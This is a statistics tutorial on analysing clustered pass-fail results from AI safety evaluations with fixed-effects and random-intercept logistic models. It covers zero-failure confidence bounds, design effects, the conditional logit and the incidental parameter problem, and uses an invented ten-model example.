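# Fixed-effects and random-intercept logistic models for clustered pass-fail results in AI safety evaluations

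## Pass-fail evaluation results and why they come in groups

Developers and government institutes test language models for safety by sending them prompts and judging the responses, often as pass or fail. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and its ordinary form assumes that the outcomes are independent of one another given the predictors. Safety results rarely satisfy that assumption because they come in groups, such as results from a hundred prompts to one model, three models from one developer, or five responses to one prompt.

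Two extensions of logistic regression account for the groups. A fixed-effects model gives every group its own free intercept, while a random-intercept model treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution. Their results differ most for groups in which every response passed, which are common when failures are rare.

### What one row records

Each row of evaluation data describes one response. It identifies the developer, the model, the prompt, the condition under which the model received the prompt, and the repeat, since evaluators often give a model the same prompt several times. The last column holds the verdict, which is 1 for a failure (an unsafe or otherwise unacceptable response) and 0 for a pass.

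| Developer | Model | Prompt | Condition | Repeat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 17 | plain | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 68 | framed | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | E | 431 | plain | 1 | 0 |

A pass-fail result depends on where evaluators set the threshold for failure. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages and input formats, raters scored responses on a five-level harmfulness scale, and the researchers counted anything above the lowest level as a successful attack. A more lenient threshold would have produced fewer failures from the same responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a failure rate is a property of the model, the prompts, the sampling and the scoring rule together.

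The repeat column matters because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refused once may get compliance the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt from a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Repeats also make it ambiguous whether the evaluator is counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts (1,640 responses) and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users face, because the card omits the number of failing responses.

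Rows from one model resemble each other because the same weights and safety training produced them all. A model that refuses one request for malware will probably refuse the next. Models from one developer may also share data and training methods, so their results presumably resemble each other too, though less strongly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data as repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and lists developers as a further source of variation. Rows can also be grouped by conversation. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested chatbots on users with delusions, each row is a turn within a conversation, and each conversation belongs to a persona.

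A group is any set of results that share an intercept, such as all the results from one model, from one developer, or on one prompt.

### The ten-model example

The evaluation below is invented and small enough to check by hand. Each of ten models answers 50 plain prompts and 50 adversarially framed ones, which use role-play or a false pretext to try to avoid a refusal. All 1,000 prompts are distinct, and each gets one response.

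| Model | Developer | Failures, 50 plain | Failures, 50 framed | Failures, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 of 500 | 24 of 500 | 32 of 1,000 |

Six of the ten models never failed, and model D accounts for half of the failures. Model C failed only on framed prompts. None of developer 4's three models failed, while developer 3 has both the worst model in the set and one that never failed.

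### Log-odds, intercepts and odds ratios

A failure rate p has to lie between 0 and 1, and a straight line does not respect those limits. Logistic regression therefore works with log-odds. The odds of failure are p / (1 − p), or failures per pass, and the log-odds (also called the logit) are the natural logarithm of that:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A failure rate of one half has log-odds of 0. Smaller rates have negative log-odds with no lower limit, and a rate of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, which causes much of the difficulty with groups that never failed.

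Let x be 0 for a plain prompt and 1 for a framed one. The ordinary logistic model is

logit(p) = α + βx

The intercept α is the log-odds of failure on a plain prompt. The coefficient β is what framing adds to the log-odds, and e^β is the odds ratio, the odds of failure on framed prompts divided by the odds on plain ones. From the totals in the table, the odds are 8/492, about 0.0163, for plain prompts and 24/476, about 0.0504, for framed ones, so α = −4.12, β = 1.13, and the odds ratio is 3.10. The risk difference, one failure rate minus the other, is 4.8% − 1.6% = 3.2 percentage points. Neither the odds ratio nor the risk difference accounts for which model produced which result.

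The risk difference implied by an odds ratio depends on the starting failure rate, so anyone who wants to know how many more harmful responses to expect needs both. If framing triples the odds of failure, a model that fails on 1% of plain prompts will fail on 2.9% of framed ones, an increase of about 2 points. A model that fails on 20% of plain prompts will fail on 43% of framed ones, an increase of about 23 points.

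### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the correlation between two randomly chosen observations from the same cluster, which is also the share of the total variance between clusters. If ρ is 0, an evaluator learns nothing about a model's other responses from one failure, whereas if ρ is 1, all of a model's responses get the same verdict and one prompt would have been enough.

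The cost in precision follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of the m results from a model has variance v, and every pair of them has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρv, so the variance of their mean is

(v / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. With m = 100 results per model and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 1,000 results have an effective sample size of about 168. Such a small correlation has this large an effect because it applies to each of the 4,950 pairs of results within every model.

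The ten-model example is somewhat worse than that. An analysis-of-variance estimate from the table, ignoring the framing, gives a ρ of about 0.08, which is rough because there are only ten groups. The design effect is then 8.9 and the effective sample size about 112. The standard error of the overall 3.2% failure rate grows from 0.56 to 1.7 percentage points. Treating the ten models' failure rates as ten observations, instead of using the 1,000 rows, gives the same standard error.

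Corrections of this size occur in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, is an extreme case. Its intraclass correlation averaged 0.896 across 30 models and its design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to roughly 130 independent observations. Safety prompts written from a handful of templates could have the same problem, and Kaur recommends that evaluators publish ρ or the effective sample size with their results.

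For logistic models, some software packages print an intraclass correlation of the form σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance of the group intercepts. Martin and colleagues warn that this number describes an unobservable continuous scale behind the 0s and 1s, and that it should not be used in the design effect. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a logistic model to attack results and found a variance of 3.67 between prompt intercepts, which gives a correlation of about one half on the unobservable scale. The correlation between the actual 0/1 results on a prompt would be lower, and much lower if failures were rare.

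The design effect also depends on which question the data are used to answer. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a design effect of 1 + (S − 1)ρ for comparing two conditions, where S measures how unevenly the conditions are distributed across the groups. When every group has the same mix of conditions, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ. The ten models each received 50 plain and 50 framed prompts, so at ρ = 0.05 the comparison of framed with plain prompts has a design effect of 0.95. If five models had received only plain prompts and the other five only framed ones, the design effect would have been 5.95 again. Vierron and Giraudeau worked with continuous outcomes, so their formula is only an approximate guide for rare failures. Still, it is fairly clear that the ten models in the example provide limited evidence about how often models in general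 fail, but much better evidence about how framing affects a model. The analysis has to account for the groups to gain this precision.

### Nested and crossed data

The prompts in the ten-model example are nested in the models, meaning that each model has its own 100 prompts and shares none with the others. In crossed data, all the models receive the same prompts. Each row is then grouped by prompt as well as by model, so the analysis needs a set of intercepts for prompts in addition to the set for models. Luettgau and colleagues describe the crossed layout as typical of benchmarks.

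Nesting makes models harder to compare. Model E's clean record may mean that E is safer than D or that E was given milder prompts, and we can't tell which from the table. Assigning prompts at random makes a large imbalance unlikely but not impossible, and prompts vary a great deal. The variance of 3.67 in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* is equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds, so the odds of success for a prompt one standard deviation above average are nearly seven times those for an average prompt.

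When models answer the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels out in comparisons between the models. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. In his worked example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The 2,400 results in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, had an intraclass correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. But every model had answered the same prompts, so the grouping made comparisons between models more precise, and applying the design effect to them would have lowered their estimated precision instead of raising it.

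### Two ways to write the group intercept

An analyst can leave the estimate alone and only widen its standard error, as Miller's clustered formula does, but the formula needs a fair number of clusters to work well. Ten models would fall well short of the minimum of about 50 clusters cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. The paper warns that even with panels of 11 to 20 models as the clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

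The alternative is to put the groups into the regression itself. Both of the models that do so start from the same line and differ in what they assume about α:

- Fixed-effects model: logit(p) = α_group + βx, with every α_group free.
- Random-intercept model: logit(p) = α_group + βx, with α_group drawn from N(μ, σ²), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

With the ten models as groups, the fixed-effects model has eleven unknowns (ten intercepts and β), and the random-intercept model has three (μ, σ² and β). In both, β compares framed with plain prompts within a single AI model, so e^β need not equal the 3.10 from the pooled totals. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the random-intercept model and the clustered standard error recover the same covariance within clusters under suitable assumptions, although the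 random-intercept model uses a single variance for all clusters even when some are far more uniform than others.

The term "fixed effects" has different meanings in two research traditions. In econometrics and political science, fixed effects are the group intercepts. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, uses the term this way and notes that groups with no failures drop out of such a fit. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) also uses it this way, and its regressions with "task fixed effects" have a separate intercept for each of fifteen tasks. In the manuals of mixed-model software, fixed effects are the coefficients that all groups share, such as β, and the group intercepts are random effects. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* follows this usage, listing model, modality and attack strategy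 as fixed effects and giving random intercepts to prompts and participants. The two usages can overlap, since a "fixed effect for model" in that list gives each language model its own free coefficient.

From here on, a fixed-effects model is a logistic regression with a separate, unrestricted intercept for every group. The paper *Analysis of variance* lists five incompatible definitions of fixed and random effects and proposes the terms "constant" and "varying" coefficients instead. One of the five connects the two models by defining fixed effects as estimates made by least squares or maximum likelihood, and random effects as estimates made with shrinkage, which pulls them toward the overall level. In Bayesian terms, the fixed-effects model is then a random-intercept model with infinite σ, which removes the shrinkage.

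## What zero failures say about a group's failure rate

Model E passed all 100 of its prompts. Before fitting a regression with an intercept for E, it helps to know which failure rates are compatible with 100 passes.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose E fails on each prompt independently with probability p. It then passes one prompt with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability

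L(p) = (1 − p)^n

This is the likelihood, the probability of the observed result at each possible failure rate. It peaks at p = 0, where it equals 1, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of E's failure rate is zero. (In a regression, the corresponding intercept goes to minus infinity, an instance of the separation problem that *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* (Williams, 2018) describes.) But a low, nonzero failure rate could easily have produced the same result. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass 100 prompts in a row 61% of the time, and a model that fails 1% of the time would do so 37% of the time. At a failure rate of 5% the chance is 0.6%, and at 10% it is about 1 in 38,000. So 100 passes are good evidence against a failure rate of 5% or 10%, but almost no evidence against 0.5%.

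The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record has become a 5% event. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this expression in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small clinical trials in which no patient has had an adverse event. The bound is 2.95% for E's 100 prompts and 5.8% for the 50 framed prompts alone, and it would be about 1.0% for 300 prompts. The "95%" means that, whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of repeated evaluations would put the bound at or above it. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that E's own rate is below 2.95%, which would require a prior distribution.

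The rule of three approximates the same bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples larger than 30. The rule gives 3% for 100 prompts and 30% for 10 prompts, where the exact bound is 25.9%.

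An evaluator can also reverse the calculation to find how many clean trials a given claim needs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI assurance, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for bounding the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

The difference between a clean record and a nearly clean one is smaller than it looks. One failure in 100 would have raised E's bound from 2.95% to only 4.7%. Model C failed three times, but if C and E had the same failure rate, three failures between them would all be C's about one time in eight. A clean record is also more likely to turn up by chance when an evaluation includes many models. If ten models each fail 2.95% of the time, at least one will have a clean record in 40% of evaluations.

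Pooling results from several models gives a tighter bound, but the bound applies to their average failure rate. Developer 4's three models have 0 failures in 300, which bounds their average rate at 1.0%. This holds even if the three rates differ, because unequal rates make zero failures across all three models less likely than equal rates with the same average. The bound for each model on its own is still 2.95%. Pooling all six models with no failures into 0 of 600 would be invalid, because the evaluator would have chosen them for having no failures.

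Using the bound as a cautious estimate can go badly wrong. Someone who assigned 2.95% to each of the six clean models would expect about 18 failures in their next 600 responses, although the last 600 had none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. They prefer a full Bayesian analysis with a prior that reflects existing knowledge, partly because supposedly neutral priors disagree when there are no events. For 0 of 100, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.98%, and the equally standard Jeffreys prior gives about half that, 0.50%. A random-intercept model in effect estimates its prior from the other groups.

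### Intervals with zero width

The interval in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. When p̂ is 0 the square root is 0 too, and the interval for model E runs from 0% to 0%. The abstract of *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when there are no adverse events. Software applies them anyway. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show such intervals vanishing on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where they wrongly suggest certainty.

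This problem is common in safety evaluations. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, an evaluation with 100 prompts has a 61% chance of producing no failures and therefore an interval of zero width. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 39% of the time.

The bootstrap fails for the same reason. It draws new samples of 100 from the 100 results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their failure rates as the interval. If all 100 results are passes, every new sample is too, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Arawjo (2026) found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly all simulations and strongly advises against them for fewer than 100 items (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*).

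More elaborate resampling does not help when there are no failures. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office-work agents, averages the repeats of each task and then resamples whole tasks, because trials within a task are correlated. This correction is sensible when an agent has taken some unsafe actions, but if it has taken none, every task average is zero, and so is the average of every resample.

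*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more developed version, a hierarchical bootstrap for its benchmark of agents that operate 15 mobile apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. The procedure keeps the apps fixed and, within each one, resamples the task templates, then the configurations (such as the stored data or the visual theme), then the repeated attempts. It computes a success rate for each app and averages the 15 rates. In a simulation, resampling only the attempts produced intervals that contained the true average 17% of the time. Also resampling configurations raised this to 56%, and adding task templates raised it to 95%.

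If the agent never succeeds on an app, every resampled outcome is zero at every level, so the app contributes no uncertainty. D'Oro and colleagues recognise this problem for single configurations, where the Wald interval has zero width if the observed rate is 0% or 100%. They report that with three attempts per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, and they use the Wilson interval at that level instead. But their bootstrap resamples the raw outcomes, not the Wilson intervals, and the paper does not discuss apps whose outcomes are all the same. Their simulation was unlikely to reveal the problem, because its apps had success rates between 16% and 62%.

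How much this matters depends on what is being estimated. If an evaluator applied the same scheme to the ten-model example, with models in place of apps, the standard error of the average failure rate would be 0.53 percentage points, all of it from models A to D. If models E to J actually failed 0.5% of the time, the correct standard error would be 0.56 percentage points, so the estimate would be only slightly too small. But the separate interval for model E would be useless, as would the interval for the average if none of the ten models had any recorded failures.

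The Wilson interval avoids the collapse because it tests each candidate rate using the variance implied by that rate, not the variance estimated from the data. With no failures, it runs from 0 to z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. For 0 of 100, the upper limit is 3.7%. The exact two-sided interval, called Clopper-Pearson, ends at 3.6%. Both limits exceed the one-sided bound of 2.95% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small independent samples.

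Every method needs some such margin. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning under safety limits, proves this by comparing two sources of a quantity whose average must stay within a safety limit. One always returns the same acceptable value, while the other occasionally returns a much worse one, often enough to push its average over the limit. The two can produce identical samples of length n, so a rule that certifies the first source on that sample must sometimes certify the second. Keeping the probability of that error below δ requires a margin even when the sample has no variance. The proof depends on the quantity 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the same as the exact bound.

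### How dependence weakens the bound

The exact bound assumes n independent trials. Suppose E's 100 prompts were 10 requests, each worded ten ways, and E's result was always the same for all ten versions of a request. The evaluation would then have only 10 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

Real rewordings fall somewhere between that extreme and independence. The beta-binomial model suits these cases. It assumes that each request has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). Kaur recommends this model over putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is defined only for whole numbers of independent trials. For 10 requests with 10 rewordings each and no failures, the two approaches give the following upper bounds.

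| Correlation within a request (ρ) | Beta-binomial | Effective sample size in the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The shortcut overstates the bound in the middle rows, but this errs on the cautious side. The harder problem is that a group with no failures provides no estimate of ρ, because its results do not vary, so the evaluator has to take ρ from other models or from a pilot study. The pilot for *ClawsBench* found a correlation of 0.48 within tasks, which is close to the value in the third row.

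Even without a correlation to estimate, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for automated AI evaluation, reports no false alarms among 20 system components. This gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once per operating regime gives 0 of 54 for the same run and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive, which seems right because the same component in a different regime is hardly an independent trial.

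The problem is worse in human red-teaming. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, and the next independent trial would be a new campaign with a different operator or a fresh start. By the exact formula, one failed campaign gives a very weak upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns.

### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

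We have assumed so far that E has a nonzero failure rate, possibly tiny, and recorded no failures by chance. Statisticians call this a sampling zero. A structural zero occurs when the test cannot produce a failure. For example, if a filter blocks every test prompt before it reaches E, E will record no failures, however many prompts the evaluator sends and however unsafe E is without the filter.

A group with a sampling zero will eventually produce failures given enough traffic. A structural zero will last as long as its cause does, but it may not be evidence about the failure rate for a user whose prompts get past the filter.

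Additional passes distinguish a structural zero from a low failure rate only slowly, and no number of them can rule out every nonzero rate. A structural zero always produces 100 passes in 100 trials, and a failure rate of 0.5% does so 61% of the time, so the evidence favours the structural zero by a factor of only 1.65. An evaluator who began with even odds would end at about 62 to 38. After 1,000 passes, the factor against the 0.5% rate would be 150. But a model that fails 0.01% of the time would probably also pass all 1,000 trials, and the factor against that rate is just 1.1. Kaur calculates that such a model would pass all 2,100 prompts in the largest of the eight test suites he reviewed 81% of the time.

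Zero failures are much stronger evidence that a group has none when the sample covers nearly the whole group. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglary reports. Finding no burglaries among 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence that there were none than finding no burglaries among 10%. If an agent can issue only 300 distinct commands and its behaviour is deterministic, testing all 300 shows whether any of them fail. Open-ended prompts can't be tested this way because there is no complete list of them.

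Using harder prompts is usually more efficient than using more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model with probability 0.9 and from an acceptable one with probability 0.1. A campaign that elicits no harm then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. With passive prompts that elicit harm from the unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from the acceptable one 0.05% of the time, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean results. But harder prompts have their own failure rate. If E fails on them, the evaluator learns that E can fail, but not how often it fails on the original prompts.

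Kaur recommends estimating the 0.9 probability with a positive control, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. The same control would be a good check for structural zeros. If a model with no safety training also records 0 of 100, the prompts, the filter or the scoring must be preventing failures, and E's zero failures are no evidence about E. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

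Inspecting the pipeline can find the cause directly. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who meet a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* found diseases with a recorded prevalence of exactly 0% in a group of heart-failure patients, mostly for technical reasons, often a missing decimal point in the diagnostic codes. Similarly, an AI evaluation might have a script that records timeouts as passes, or an automated judge that never returns a 1. Filter logs are especially useful because they can show how many prompts reached the model. If the filter stopped 90 of E's 100 prompts, E itself has passed only 10, and the bound on its failure rate for prompts that get through is 25.9%.

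### Mixture models

Statisticians also have a model for data that may contain both kinds of zero. A zero-inflated model, which is a type of mixture model, assumes that a group is unable to fail with probability w and otherwise fails at rate p. The probability of no failures in n trials is then

w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

Results from one group can't determine both w and p. If the group has no failures, w = 1 fits perfectly with any p, and p = 0 fits perfectly with any w. Results from several groups provide more information, because the groups with failures give an estimate of p.

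In the ten-model example, models A to D failed 32 times in 400, so p is about 8%. At that rate, a clean record has a probability of only 0.02%. The fitted model therefore treats practically all six clean records as structural zeros, with w at about 0.6, and gives a 99.98% probability that E is unable to fail.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that every model able to fail does so at the same rate. An alternative is that all ten models can fail, with rates that follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.16 and 4.84. This distribution has a mean of 3.2% and puts most of the rates close to zero. It also predicts that six of the ten models will have no recorded failures, and it fits the counts slightly better than the mixture does, with a log-likelihood of −19.8 against −20.4. E's expected failure rate under the beta distribution is about 0.15%.

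Testing more AI models would help an analyst choose between the beta distribution and the mixture, because the beta distribution implies that about 14% of models will fail once or twice in 100 prompts, while the mixture implies fewer than 1%. But if the analyst then let failure rates vary within the mixture, it would again be hard to distinguish from a distribution without structural zeros. The two would differ mainly in how many models have a failure rate of exactly zero and how many have a rate well below 1%, and models of both kinds usually pass all 100 prompts.

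## Logistic regression with a separate intercept for every group

A fixed-effects model estimates each group's intercept separately and requires no assumption about how failure rates vary between groups, so the analyst need not choose between a beta distribution and a mixture. However, a group with no failures contributes nothing to the estimate of β, the effect of framing.

There are two ways to fit the model. The unconditional estimator estimates all the intercepts together with β, and the conditional logit removes the intercepts before estimating β.

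### One dummy variable per group

A dummy variable is a column that equals 1 for the rows of one group and 0 for all other rows. With ten dummies and no overall constant, ordinary logistic regression estimates the ten models' intercepts along with β. Let y_gi be the i-th verdict in group g (1 for a failure), x_gi its condition (1 for framed) and p_gi its fitted failure probability. The log-likelihood is

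ℓ = Σ_g Σ_i [y_gi (α_g + βx_gi) − ln(1 + e^(α_g + βx_gi))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each unknown is zero. This gives the score equations:

Σ_i (y_gi − p_gi) = 0, for each group g

Σ_g Σ_i x_gi (y_gi − p_gi) = 0

The first equation makes the fitted number of failures in each group equal the observed number. The second makes the fitted number of failures on framed prompts, summed across all groups, equal the observed total, which is 24 in the ten-model example.

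Model E has no failures, so the equation for α_E becomes −Σ_i p_Ei = 0. Any finite intercept makes every p_Ei positive, so the equation holds only in the limit as α_E goes to minus infinity. In the equation for β, E's terms are −x_Ei p_Ei, which shrink to zero as the probabilities do. Deleting E's rows would therefore not change the estimate of β. The same is true of models F to J, so 600 of the 1,000 rows have no effect on the estimate. A group in which every response failed has an estimated intercept of plus infinity and also has no effect on the estimate of β.

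This is a case of separation, where a predictor perfectly divides failures from passes and its estimated coefficient grows without bound. Here the predictor is E's dummy, because every row where it equals 1 is a pass.

Solving the equations for the other four models gives β = 1.225, an odds ratio of 3.40, and the following intercepts.

| Model | Intercept | Fitted failure rate, plain | Fitted failure rate, framed |
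|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.21 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| B | −3.72 | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| C | −4.26 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| D | −2.40 | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| E to J | −∞ | 0% | 0% |

Model C passed all of its plain prompts, yet its fitted failure rate on them is 1.4%. Its three failures on framed prompts keep its intercept finite, and the shared β determines how the fit divides those failures between the two conditions. If each model had its own β, the estimate for C would diverge to infinity, because C failed only on framed prompts.

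The odds ratio of 3.40 is higher than the 3.10 from the pooled totals. Pooling models with different failure rates pulls an odds ratio towards 1, even when every model receives the same mix of prompts.

### What software prints and what it drops

A finite search cannot reach minus infinity. The usual fitting algorithm lowers E's intercept by about 1 at each step and stops when the likelihood barely improves. At an intercept of −10, E's log-likelihood is within about 0.01 of its limit, and at −20 it is within a millionth.

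Programs that keep the rows, such as R's glm function, print whatever value they have reached when they stop. For model E this might be an intercept of −20 with a standard error of about 1,500, and both numbers depend on the stopping rule. The 95% interval for E's failure rate then runs from 0% to 100%, although 100 passes are enough to bound the rate below 2.95%. The significance test gives a p-value of 0.99, which, read literally, means that the data provide no evidence against a failure rate of one half (log-odds of zero). The estimates for β and for models A to D are unaffected.

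Other programs drop the rows and print a note. The manual for Stata's *clogit*, a command that fits the conditional logit, has an example on union membership with 26,200 observations of 4,434 women. The program omits 2,744 of the women, of whom 2,481 never belonged to a union and 263 always did, leaving 12,035 observations, 46% of the total. According to the manual, the omitted observations are perfectly valid but have no effect on the estimates. R's conditional logit drops such groups too, as Lumley (2009) confirmed in *clogit comparison between Stata and R* to a user who got different sample sizes from the two programs. SAS, another statistics package, reports them as uninformative strata.

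When events are rare, the omitted groups can contain most of the data. The largest loss Beck knew of was in a study of military disputes between states, where 93% of the data did not enter the likelihood. The ten-model example loses 60%. A reader who sees only the final sample size can't tell whether the evaluation had four models or ten, so the number of omitted groups should appear next to the estimate.

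### The conditional logit

The conditional logit takes the number of failures in each group as given and uses only the information about which responses failed. Chamberlain (1979) proposed it in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* for data with many small groups, such as siblings or people surveyed a few times.

Suppose group g has n_g responses and k_g failures. Under the fixed-effects model, the probability of its exact sequence of verdicts is

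e^(α_g k_g) × e^(β Σ_i x_gi y_gi) / Π_i (1 + e^(α_g + βx_gi))

Any other arrangement of the same number of failures has the same first factor and the same denominator. Dividing by the total probability of all these arrangements cancels both, which leaves

P(y_g | k_g) = e^(β Σ_i x_gi y_gi) / Σ_d e^(β Σ_i x_gi d_i)

The sum in the denominator runs over every sequence d of n_g zeros and ones that contains exactly k_g ones. The intercept cancels out, so β is the only unknown. The analyst takes the logarithm of this probability for each group, adds these up and finds the β that maximises the total.

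Model C's three failures could have fallen among its 100 prompts in 161,700 ways. If framing had no effect, these would all be equally likely, and the chance of all three failures being on framed prompts would be 12%. With an odds ratio of 3.4, the chance is 45%, and it approaches 100% as the odds ratio grows. The estimate of β from C's results alone would therefore be infinite. Including models A, B and D keeps it finite because each also failed on plain prompts.

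For model D, with 16 failures, the number of arrangements is about 1.3 × 10^18, too many to list. Stata computes the denominator with a recursion. Let f(T, k) be the sum over all ways of placing k failures among the first T responses. The T-th response either passes, leaving k failures among the first T − 1, or fails, leaving k − 1, so

f(T, k) = f(T − 1, k) + f(T − 1, k − 1) × e^(βx_T)

Computing time depends on the number of failures or passes in a group, whichever is smaller, so the calculation is fast when failures are rare. Time becomes a concern only when the smaller number reaches about 100.

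Model E has k = 0, and there is only one way to arrange zero failures. The numerator and denominator are both e^0 = 1, so the conditional probability is 1 whatever β is, and its logarithm adds 0 to the total. If all 100 of E's responses had failed, there would again be only one arrangement. The numerator and denominator would both be e^(50β), so the probability would still be 1.

In the ten-model example, the conditional logit gives β = 1.213 and the regression with dummies gives 1.225, a negligible difference given the standard error of 0.43. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.5 to 7.8.

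### The incidental parameter problem

The two estimators can give very different results when groups are small. Neyman and Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood can fail when the number of unknowns grows along with the data. They called unknowns that each affect only a few observations incidental parameters. If each prompt has its own intercept, every new prompt adds an intercept that must be estimated from only a few responses. Adding prompts therefore does not shrink the errors in the intercepts, and those errors distort β. According to *Identification in Discrete Choice Models*, the estimates are in general inconsistent (they do not converge to the true value) unless the groups grow in size as well as number.

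The problem is easiest to see with two responses per group. Suppose an evaluator sends one AI model 200 prompts, each once in plain form and once with an adversarial framing.

| Plain version | Framed version | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 180 |
| Pass | Fail | 12 |
| Fail | Pass | 4 |
| Fail | Fail | 4 |

Each prompt is a group. The 180 prompts with two passes and the 4 with two failures contribute nothing to either estimator, which leaves 16 prompts with one pass and one failure each.

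In the conditional logit, the probability that a single failure falls on the framed version rather than the plain one is e^β / (1 + e^β). Setting this equal to the observed share, 12/16, gives an odds ratio of e^β = 12/4 = 3.

With a dummy variable for each prompt, the score equation for each of these 16 prompts requires the two fitted probabilities to add up to 1, since the prompt has one failure. Two probabilities add up to 1 when their log-odds are equal and opposite, so α + (α + β) = 0 and α = −β/2. The log-odds of failure on the framed version are then α + β = β/2, which is the same for all 16 prompts. The equation for β requires the 16 fitted probabilities for framed versions to add up to 12, so each is 0.75, which corresponds to odds of 3. So e^(β/2) = 3, and the odds ratio e^β is 9.

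The same algebra applies to any paired data of this kind, so the estimate of β with dummies is always twice the conditional estimate. As the number of prompts grows, the conditional estimate approaches the true β, while the estimate with dummies approaches 2β and its standard error shrinks.

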